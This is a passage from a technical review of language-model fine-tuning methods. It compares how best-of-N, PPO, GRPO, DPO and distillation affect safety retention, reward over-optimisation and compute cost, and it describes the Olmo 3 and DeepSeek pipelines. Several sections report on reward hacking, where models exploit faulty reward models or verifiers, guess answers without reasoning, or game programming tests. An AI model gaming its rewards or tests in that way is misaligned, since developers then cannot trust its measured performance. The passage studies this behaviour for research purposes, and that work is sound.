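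When correct answers are on average as safe as wrong ones, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. Equal safety is plausible for arithmetic but not for a task such as breaking into a computer system, where success may itself be unsafe. The identity also applies to one prompt at a time, so it does not cover how updates on some prompts change the model's response to others. For harmful requests, that is the greater risk, because they rarely appear in a mathematics dataset.

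Chen and colleagues come closest to a direct test. Two of their benchmarks measure safety, and RL preserved the average across benchmarks far better than supervised training did. But they report safety only as part of that average, where stable mathematics scores could mask a loss of refusals. A cleaner experiment would train one safety-trained model to the same new-task accuracy with each method, then report how often each resulting model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

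## Which methods exploit errors in the reward most?

Training can also go wrong on the new task itself, because a reward model or verifier only approximates what developers want. In over-optimisation, the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. When a verifier supplies the reward, researchers usually call this reward hacking.

Suppose a reward model correctly gives A and B a reward of 0 and C a reward of 1, but wrongly gives 2 to D, a garbled, worthless response. The reference policy produces D once in a million responses. The table shows the optimum of the KL-regularised objective for different penalties.

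| $\beta$ | Probability of C | Probability of D | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.10 | 0.000001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.0005 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.008 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 2.00 | 0.0002 |

As the penalty weakens, the measured reward only rises, while the true reward peaks and then collapses.

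Some methods reach a response like D more easily than others. Methods that sample from the current policy use the reward model to score whatever that policy now writes, including text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The policy can reach such text in small steps. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps, and each round of training then makes the answers a little longer. An offline method never queries a reward model during training, but its loss can let the policy drift towards responses that the data never covered.

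Best-of-N chooses only among responses sampled from the reference policy. The chance that a given response appears among $N$ samples is at most $N$ times its original probability, so best-of-16 returns D at most 16 times in a million. Best-of-N would need about 693,000 samples to have an even chance of returning D.

### How far best-of-N can drift

The same reasoning limits the KL divergence. Rank the reference policy's responses by reward and let $u$ be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single sample, every value of $u$ is equally likely. For the best of $N$, the density is $N u^{N-1}$, which gives

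$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N = 16$ this is about 1.84 nats (units of divergence measured with natural logarithms). The value is exact if no two responses have the same reward. Ties make it an upper bound, because choosing at random among tied responses changes the distribution less than a strict ranking would. With the correct rewards in the running example, best-of-16 drifts only 1.42 nats.

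The bound grows slowly with $N$, reaching 5.9 nats at $N = 1{,}000$, but it applies to a single round of training. Two rounds that each reproduce the best-of-16 distribution exactly are equivalent to best-of-256, which has a bound of 4.55 nats. Further rounds raise the bound more.

### Best-of-N against reinforcement learning

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic comparison of the two approaches. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, from which they trained smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies with best-of-N or PPO and tracked the gold score. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$, the gold score followed

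$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and $\beta$ is not the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that best-of-N peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and RL peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Best-of-N loses its whole gain at twice its peak distance, and RL does so at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $N = 60{,}000$.

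At equal KL divergence, best-of-N had both improved and over-optimised more than RL. But a policy can drift without affecting the reward, so this doesn't show that best-of-N exploits errors in the reward more. In the running example, swapping the probabilities of A and B gives (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), which has a KL divergence of 0.21 nats and leaves the reward at 0.1. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.22 nats and raises the probability of C to 0.34. PPO changes the policy at every step, and some of that change is unrelated to the reward, like the swap. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

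At equal proxy scores, RL and best-of-N looked much more alike. RL exploited the proxy more at first, with a larger gap between its proxy and gold scores. But its gold score peaked higher than best-of-N's, so RL produces the better policy if training stops near that peak.

An explicit KL penalty did not help PPO reach a higher gold score at a given divergence. It acted like early stopping, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. More preference data did help. The researchers also extrapolated from their formula that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback $k$ times during training would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$, assuming the constants stayed the same and the distances were additive. They did not test this experimentally.

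The relation between data and drift remained unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A larger budget can improve quality up to the limit set by the data, beyond which further drift only adds the risk of exploiting errors. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the data support a budget of about 8.7 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that limit by only 2.3 nats.

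In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Aouad and colleagues found that the predicted square-root form fitted well for both best-of-N and policy tilting, which reweights the reference policy's responses by their proxy reward. This suggests that the preference data limit what can be gained with either method. They did not test PPO or GRPO. Best-of-N can still exploit errors in the reward despite its limited reach. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used a proxy that was wrong only for the very highest scores, and the true reward still eventually fell as $N$ grew.

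### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO shows the same rise and fall, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise text. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related loss that stops widening the gap between the two responses once it is large enough. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each loss and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

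For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a weak penalty usually did best after a quarter of one pass over the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. Correcting for response length did not fix this, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long answers.

Gao's formula for RL fitted these results well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form that described best-of-N, fitted about equally well. The RL formula's fit therefore shows only that DPO follows a curve similar to PPO's, not that it over-optimises in the same way.

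Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the weakness described in the coverage argument, which is that the loss can be just as low for a policy that puts most of its probability on responses outside the data. In a small simulated task with one preference pair, training moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data and made the sequences in the pair less likely.

This study did not test an online method. The closest controlled comparison is the 2024 experiment by Tang, Guo and colleagues described earlier, which applied the same IPO loss to online and offline data. Both versions over-optimised, and the offline version lost more quality as it drifted. So fresh samples can expose errors in a reward model and still reduce over-optimisation overall, because they also show where the policy is drifting.

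### Reweighting the old pairs

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, tried to obtain this benefit from offline data. Near the start of training, the DPO loss contains a term of about $\beta^2 \Delta^2 / 8$, where $\Delta$ is the shift in the log-probability gap. On pairs from the current policy, this term pushes in the same direction as a KL penalty. On old pairs it doesn't, and it can even raise the probability of responses outside the data. Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies the loss for each pair by a capped importance weight:

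$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IS-DPO}} = -w \log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad w = \min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},\ \epsilon\right)$$

The cap $\epsilon$ prevents a few pairs from dominating. The weights add no information about responses that are missing from the data, but they can stop training. In the earlier coverage example, the policy had drifted until D had a probability of 0.9 and A, B and C shared the rest. The ratios for C and A are then 0.86 and 0.015, so the pair "C over A" has a weight of only 0.013. IS-DPO therefore barely trains on this pair, whereas ordinary DPO would keep training on it, but neither method pulls the policy back from D.

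Nguyen and colleagues tested IS-DPO with Llama-3.2-3B. In summarisation with a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.01$), most earlier methods peaked after 30 to 40 per cent of the data and then declined, while IS-DPO levelled off at a KL divergence of about 30 nats without declining. Best-of-N would need nearly 40 trillion samples to reach that divergence, which is further evidence that raw KL is a poor measure of exploitation.

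The table gives results on chat tasks with $\beta = 0.05$. The first two columns are win rates in per cent on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, according to a reward model and to GPT-4.

| Method | Reward model | GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2.0, % wins | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 | 71.1 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 81.5 | 66.5 | 5.77 | 5.29 |
| DPO with a length correction | 83.9 | 58.0 | 3.71 | 5.24 |
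| χ-PO | 81.3 | 67.2 | 6.85 | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6 | 74.0 | 6.33 | 5.44 |

IS-DPO beat DPO by about 3 points with both judges. χ-PO, which uses a stronger penalty on drift, also avoided the decline in summarisation and did better on AlpacaEval. The reward model ranked the length-corrected method second and GPT-4 ranked it last, so the choice of judge can reverse a conclusion about over-optimisation. All the methods in the table are offline, so these results don't show whether reweighting can replace fresh samples.

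### Does one algorithm exploit reward models more?

Direct comparisons of whole algorithms give no stable ranking. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compared DPO, GRPO and A2C, an RL method that, like PPO, uses a value model. With Gemma2-9B, A2C raised the proxy reward without a matching gain in win rate, and DPO finished with the highest win rate. With Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO showed persistent reward hacking, but A2C showed no clear signs of it. DPO had a lower proxy reward but a much higher win rate, about 74 per cent. With Qwen3-4B-Base, neither RL method showed sustained hacking, and ordinary GRPO reached a win rate of about 84 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for DPO.

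The algorithms differ in more than one of the three choices, so these results cannot show which choice caused the differences. They are still evidence against any general claim that GRPO is safer than a method with a value model, or that DPO always gives up quality in exchange for lower proxy reward.

### Faulty verifiers

A verifier can also accept wrong answers, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. In theory, the KL-regularised optimum does not make these errors more likely relative to correct answers, because equally rewarded responses keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model.

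Actual training can depart from this optimum. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) showed this with a transformer small enough to calculate the probability of every response. The model answered 64 two-digit multiplication problems, and the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. The study kept this error rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. Before RL, wrong answers made up an average of 12.8 per cent of the accepted responses to each problem.

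After RL, that share was 2.5 per cent when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, and averaged 16.0 per cent when one wrong answer was accepted on all 64. True accuracy was 97.4 and 84.0 per cent, respectively. Runs with the shared error varied widely. The median run ended at 11 per cent, and one reached 56 per cent. At the next higher learning rate, however, errors became much more common in all ten runs.

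This happens because the problems share parameters, so accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. When the researchers gave every problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing an error no longer mattered. In a simplified version of their theory, an error grows if the share of problems on which it is accepted exceeds the model's current pass rate. An error accepted on 30 per cent of problems could therefore spread while the pass rate is 20 per cent and shrink once the rate reaches 50 per cent. The researchers caution that this rule does not predict a run's final outcome.

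The main experiment by Li and colleagues does not test whether negative gradients protect against hacking, because it varied the verifier's mistakes and kept the method's use of negative gradients fixed. Their description of the downward push on the error as coming through the baseline might suggest such protection. However, the experiment used exact average updates on the current policy, which a baseline does not change. Without a baseline, rewarding other answers on the problems where the verifier rejects the error would push the error down by the same amount.

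In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) varied the negative gradient by training three models on correct responses only, on wrong responses only, or on both. When trained only on correct responses, Qwen3-8B-Base began to guess final answers without reasoning, which they call reward hacking. The same model produced garbled text when trained only on wrong responses. The guessing is a side observation on one model, so it is only weak evidence that negative gradients discourage such shortcuts.

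Changing the fine-tuning method does not remove errors in the reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a complete record of training, including the prompts, responses, verifier labels and gradients, looks the same whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong. A trainer with only this record therefore cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct responses, even with a KL penalty. That guarantee requires outside information, such as human checks of some accepted responses.

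### Missing comparisons

Controlled experiments with verifiers mostly measure accuracy. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with supervised training on samples that the verifier had marked correct. Both methods used the same prompts and verifier, and on two of the three prompt sets they also used the same number of samples. GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 points higher on a counting task. Repeating this comparison with a verifier that accepts known errors would show which method exploits them more.

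In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-7B exploited programming tests at a rate of 0.04 before fine-tuning and 0.41 after supervised fine-tuning followed by RL. Two methods can't be compared by applying them to the same model in succession like this, because RL started from a model that supervised fine-tuning had already changed.

We found no controlled comparison of how much reward hacking different training methods cause in agents. Agents use tools over many steps, so they have more ways to interfere with their own tests. We also found no study that varied only sample reuse and measured hacking. Reuse could limit hacking by keeping the policy near older samples, or worsen it by repeatedly reinforcing an error that the reward accepted.

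## What do the choices cost, and how do current training pipelines combine them?

A method that trains better models can still be a poor choice if it takes too much computing time. The largest difference in computing time comes from generating responses, which an offline method does only once.

### The cost of one update

Training takes resources to generate responses, score them, compute the gradient, and hold the necessary models in memory. We can measure the arithmetic in units of one forward pass, in which the policy processes a response and computes the probability of every token. Generating a response takes about one unit. Computing the gradient takes about three, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change.

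With common settings, a model in training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for its weights, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages. A model that only generates or scores text needs about 2 bytes per parameter. The table applies these rules to models of 7 billion parameters each.

| Method | Generation | Scoring | Gradient | Models in memory | Memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
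| Supervised fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 3 | policy | 112 |
| DPO | 0 | 1 | 3 | policy, reference | 126 |
| REINFORCE or GRPO with a verifier, no KL penalty | 1 | 0 | 3 | policy, generating copy | 126 |
| REINFORCE or GRPO with a reward model and KL penalty | 1 | 2 | 3 | policy, generating copy, reference, reward model | 154 |
| PPO with a reward model and KL penalty | 1 | 3 | 6 | the same four and a value model | 266 |

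The compute figures are per response, so a DPO pair needs twice the compute its row shows. The memory figures leave out intermediate results, which grow with response length. Because DPO's dataset is fixed, a trainer can compute the reference probabilities once and then remove the reference model from memory. PPO needs the most resources because it also trains a value model. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of DeepSeek's models, reports that the developers used GRPO for DeepSeek-V3 to reduce memory use and speed up training.

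### Why generation takes most of the time

By this count, GRPO with a verifier needs no more resources than DPO, but measurements show that generating responses takes up much of the time in RL training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which generation took about 70 per cent, 85 per cent and, with long responses, over 90 per cent of each RL step. In the paper's own runs, it took 49 per cent with fairly short responses and 58 per cent with longer reasoning. All these figures are for synchronous training, where the trainer waits for every response before updating.

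Generation is slow because a model writes one token at a time and reads all its weights from memory for each one. Gradient computation handles all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that its 7-billion-parameter model used 43 per cent of the chips' arithmetic capacity in pretraining but only 1 per cent when generating responses for RL, even after much optimisation. At those rates, one unit of generation would take about 14 times as long as three units of gradient computation, or 93 per cent of the total time. Response lengths vary too, and in synchronous training the longest response delays the rest of the batch.

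Olmo 3's developers therefore ran generation and training at the same time on separate machines. In a typical run, generating a batch took 1,000 seconds and training on one took 125. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they used 20 machines for generation and 8 for training, and the training machines spent 75 per cent of the time waiting. They report that generation used about 5 times as much compute as training, although these figures imply a ratio of 10. For the smaller model, which used 7 machines for generation and 2 for training, they report a ratio of 14, which is consistent with their figures.

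### When is a second update cheaper than a new batch?

Suppose a synchronous step takes 80 seconds for generation, 5 for scoring and 15 for the gradient update. A new batch then costs 100 seconds, and a second pass over the old batch costs only 15. Let $f$ be the progress from the second pass as a fraction of the progress from the first. The second pass is worthwhile if

$$f > \frac{U}{G + S + U}$$

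where $G$, $S$ and $U$ are the times for generation, scoring and the update. Here the threshold is 0.15. If responses are short and the three times are 45, 5 and 50 seconds, it rises to 0.5.

The next table shows progress per 100 seconds, assuming that each further pass brings half as much progress as the one before. The progress from one pass over fresh samples counts as 1.

| Passes over each batch | Long responses (80, 5, 15 s) | Short responses (45, 5, 50 s) |
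|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 0.75 |

Three passes are best for long responses, but for short ones two are no better than one, and a third wastes time. That each pass is worth half as much as the one before is only an assumption, and a later pass can be useless or harmful when old samples make training unstable.

If generation and training run in parallel, the trainer can reuse a batch while it waits for the next one. In the Olmo 3 run with 1,000 seconds of generation and 125 of training, the trainer could have made eight passes over each batch without delaying the next, so any positive $f$ would save time. A developer can also move machines from training to generation to produce fresh samples faster.

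Faster generation does not guarantee more efficient training, because a change that speeds up each step may increase the number of steps needed. Gholipour and colleagues therefore define efficiency by the resources needed to reach a given level of quality. Of the 80 methods they compared, only 12 were reported to both make generation less resource-intensive and reduce the amount of generation needed for learning.

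### How Olmo 3 reduced the cost of generation

Olmo 3's reasoning models produced responses that averaged 14,628 tokens and could run to about 32,000. If each machine had waited for its whole batch to finish, up to 54 per cent of the generation compute would have been wasted. The developers instead started a new response as soon as one ended. This change and better coordination between processes raised speed in a benchmark from 881 to 1,358 tokens per second.

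Updating the generator's weights in the middle of a response raised the speed further, to 2,949 tokens per second. The generator keeps its stored computations from the old weights and continues the response with the new ones, so the beginning of a response can come from an older policy than the end. Ettinger and colleagues report no loss of accuracy. The method gives up strictly on-policy sampling for speed, but its samples are still much more recent than those in an offline dataset.

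Groups in which all responses earn the same reward also waste compute on generation, because they provide no learning signal in GRPO. If a model solves a problem 90 per cent of the time, all eight responses in a group are correct with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. OlmoRL, the RL stage of Olmo 3, discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This keeps the batch size steady, but the discarded responses take as much compute to generate as the useful ones.

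### Three stages in Olmo 3 Think

Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, goes through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RL, in that order. The stages take different positions on the three choices:

| Stage | Source of responses | Fresh samples | Reuse | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | mostly other models, such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | no | two passes over the dataset | no |
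| DPO | Qwen3-32B (preferred), Qwen3-0.6B (dispreferred) | no | one pass over the dataset | yes |
| OlmoRL, based on GRPO | the current policy or a slightly older one | nearly | the clipped loss permits it | yes |

OlmoRL subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, and it has no KL penalty. Its developers say removing the penalty allowed larger changes to the policy and did not cause over-optimisation or instability.

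The pipeline includes DPO because imitation had stopped helping. On a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, further supervised training on responses from Qwen3-32B lowered the average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, with drops on all ten. Training with DPO on the same responses, paired with much worse ones from Qwen3-0.6B, raised the average to 72.9. Because both runs used the same preferred responses, this is good evidence that the contrast with a worse response helped, although DPO's loss also differs from the supervised loss by using a reference policy.

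After DPO, the model had lower entropy but a higher chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. This happened even though a trained reasoning model would rarely write such poor responses, so they might be expected to cause the squeezing effect. Stopping early may have helped. In experiments for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a reasoning trace, performance on some tasks peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell.

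The contrast between preferred and dispreferred responses also mattered for Instruct. When the developers drew both responses from strong models, the average score was 55.4, no better than with the previous generation's dataset. The score rose to 57.4 when they always included responses from weak models and used the worst response as the dispreferred one. This is consistent with the earlier finding that pairs of very similar responses cause likelihood displacement.

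The GPU times for the 32-billion-parameter model show how much compute can vary between stages. One supervised run took 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. A DPO run took at most 64 GPUs for 18 hours, or about 1,150 GPU-hours. After the first release, the developers continued RL on 224 GPUs for another 21 days, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. Supervised training used more compute than DPO partly because it made two passes over about 2.3 million examples, while the DPO data had 200,000 prompts.

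### What happens when a stage is dropped or moved?

Ettinger and colleagues also trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model without DPO, without RL, and without either. RL lasted 1,000 steps in this test. The table shows three of the ten benchmarks included in the average.

| Stages | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
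| Supervised, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Supervised, RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| Supervised, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points and RL alone added 1.8. Together they added 4.0, so the two gains mostly add up. DPO helped more with programming, and RL helped more with following precise instructions. These are single runs, and differences of a point or less mean little.

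The test also understates what RL can achieve with longer training. When the developers extended RL on the larger model from 750 to 2,300 steps, its score on IFBench, another test of precise instruction following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and performance had still not levelled off.

They concluded that DPO gives RL a better starting point than supervised training alone. The table supports that, but it does not show that DPO has to come before RL, because no run used RL before DPO. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the developers of Apertus 1.5, another open model, did use that order, with supervised fine-tuning followed by RL, then DPO, then a final alignment stage.

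Pipelines with the same stage names can also get their samples from different sources. Like Olmo 3 Think, the earlier OLMo 2 used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RL, but *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that some of the DPO responses came from development versions of OLMo 2 itself. Those responses were much closer to on-policy than the Qwen responses used for Olmo 3 Think.

The best checkpoint at one stage isn't always the best start for the next. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the developers limited how much longer preferred chat responses could be than dispreferred ones. This lowered scores after DPO, especially in mathematics, but produced a better model after RL. They suggest that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit in RL. They also found that supervised training for Instruct worked better when it started from the supervised reasoning model. The average score was 47.8, compared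 with 44.5 otherwise, and the answers stayed short.

A later training stage can undo part of an earlier gain. In the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, RL raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 23.3 to 57.9 per cent, but the win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 69.7 to 59.8 per cent. In a separate test, RL on precise instructions alone also hurt chat performance, but mixing in other tasks prevented this.

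### DeepSeek's specialists

DeepSeek's developers have used RL both to produce data for supervised training and to finish a model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how they first trained a base model with GRPO, then used its responses, among others, for supervised fine-tuning, followed by more GRPO. They then returned to the original base model and fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples, filtered from the RL-trained model's samples, and about 200,000 other examples. The last stage was again GRPO. Supervised training could thus pass on what a model had learned through RL, much as it did when Sheng and colleagues replayed saved responses.

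For DeepSeek-V3.2, which leaves out stale failures, the developers finished with RL on a mixture of tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces that mixed stage. The new pipeline has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics or programming.
2. Train each specialist with GRPO, using rewards for its domain. This step uses fresh samples and negative gradients.
3. Train a single student to match more than ten specialists on responses that the student generates.

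The developers say they use this order because combining abilities by averaging weights or by mixed RL often makes performance worse, and learning from specialists largely avoids this. Zhao and colleagues call this role behavioural consolidation, in which a stage preserves or transfers abilities the model has already learned. It complements the support expansion and policy reshaping described earlier.

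DeepSeek-V4 also has no separate reward model that outputs a single number. For tasks that a program can't check, the policy judges responses against written criteria, and RL trains it to judge as well as to answer. This keeps one fewer model in memory, but the policy must generate text for each judgement.

### On-policy distillation

The last step of DeepSeek-V4 is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and the teacher scores every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) uses the advantage

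$$A_t = \log \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +1.1. The average advantage over the student's samples is the negative of the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher, so raising this average brings the student closer to the teacher.

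On-policy distillation is similar to REINFORCE on the three choices. It uses fresh samples, optionally reuses them, and has a negative gradient wherever the student gives a token more probability than the teacher does. It differs in how much information each response provides, which the three choices don't cover. Unlike GRPO, it can assign a large negative advantage to the token where the reasoning went wrong and almost none to the rest. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the teacher penalised the phrases that led the student to a wrong final answer, but not the answer itself, which was predictable from those phrases.

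The running example shows that the benefit depends on having many tokens. If the student is the reference policy, the teacher is the optimum for $\beta = 0.25$, and each response counts as one token, the advantages of A, B and C are −1.85, −1.85 and +2.15. The average update is (−0.24, −0.12, +0.36), exactly four times the REINFORCE update, so with only one token to score, distillation moves the policy in the same average direction as RL.

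A single sampled token also gives a noisy estimate of the divergence, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this noise often makes training unstable. Its training method therefore compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary at each position, which takes more memory and computation but removes the noise from sampling the next token.

### How much does on-policy distillation save?

Thinking Machines Lab started with a Qwen3-8B-Base model that scored 60 per cent on AIME 2024 after supervised training on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70 per cent. The lab estimated that reaching 70 per cent with more supervised training would take about 2 million prompts. By that estimate, distillation used 9 times less compute if the supervised dataset already existed, and about 30 times less if the teacher model had to generate it. Nobody ran the longer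 supervised training, so both ratios assume that scores would have kept rising on the earlier trend.

The lab was following a result from Qwen's developers, who had compared RL and on-policy distillation from the same supervised model:

| Training | AIME 2024, % | GPQA-Diamond, % | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| With RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

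*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) counts the lab's work as independent confirmation that the method is efficient. The lab's results confirm that the method produces a large gain with little compute, but they don't confirm the exact comparison with RL, because the lab took its RL figures for this task from Qwen's report.

In a more direct comparison, the lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL and then distilled the result back into the base model. Distillation matched the RL-trained model's performance in fewer than 10 steps, whereas RL had taken 70. The lab estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute. That estimate excludes the RL run that produced the teacher, so it covers only the compute needed to copy an ability that another model has already learned.

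The lab also tested whether distillation could restore lost abilities. Training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat raised its score on questions about the company from 18 to 36 per cent, but lowered instruction following from 85 to 79 per cent. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised instruction following to 83 per cent and the company score to 41 per cent. By contrast, supervised training of Qwen3-32B on its own samples made it worse at following instructions. Each batch differs slightly from the model's full distribution, so the updates move the model away from its starting point, and the samples become off-policy. In distillation, the student keeps generating new responses, and training moves it back towards the fixed teacher.

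Prompts can be reused far more than samples. The lab trained a student model on a single mathematics problem for 20 steps, with 256 new responses at each step, and the student came close to its teacher's score on AIME 2024.

The student still has to produce responses to which the teacher assigns a reasonable probability. The lab therefore began with supervised training when the student lacked the necessary knowledge, and needed much larger batches when the teacher and student behaved very differently. A suitable teacher must also exist. For DeepSeek-V4, the developers first had to train each specialist teacher with GRPO.
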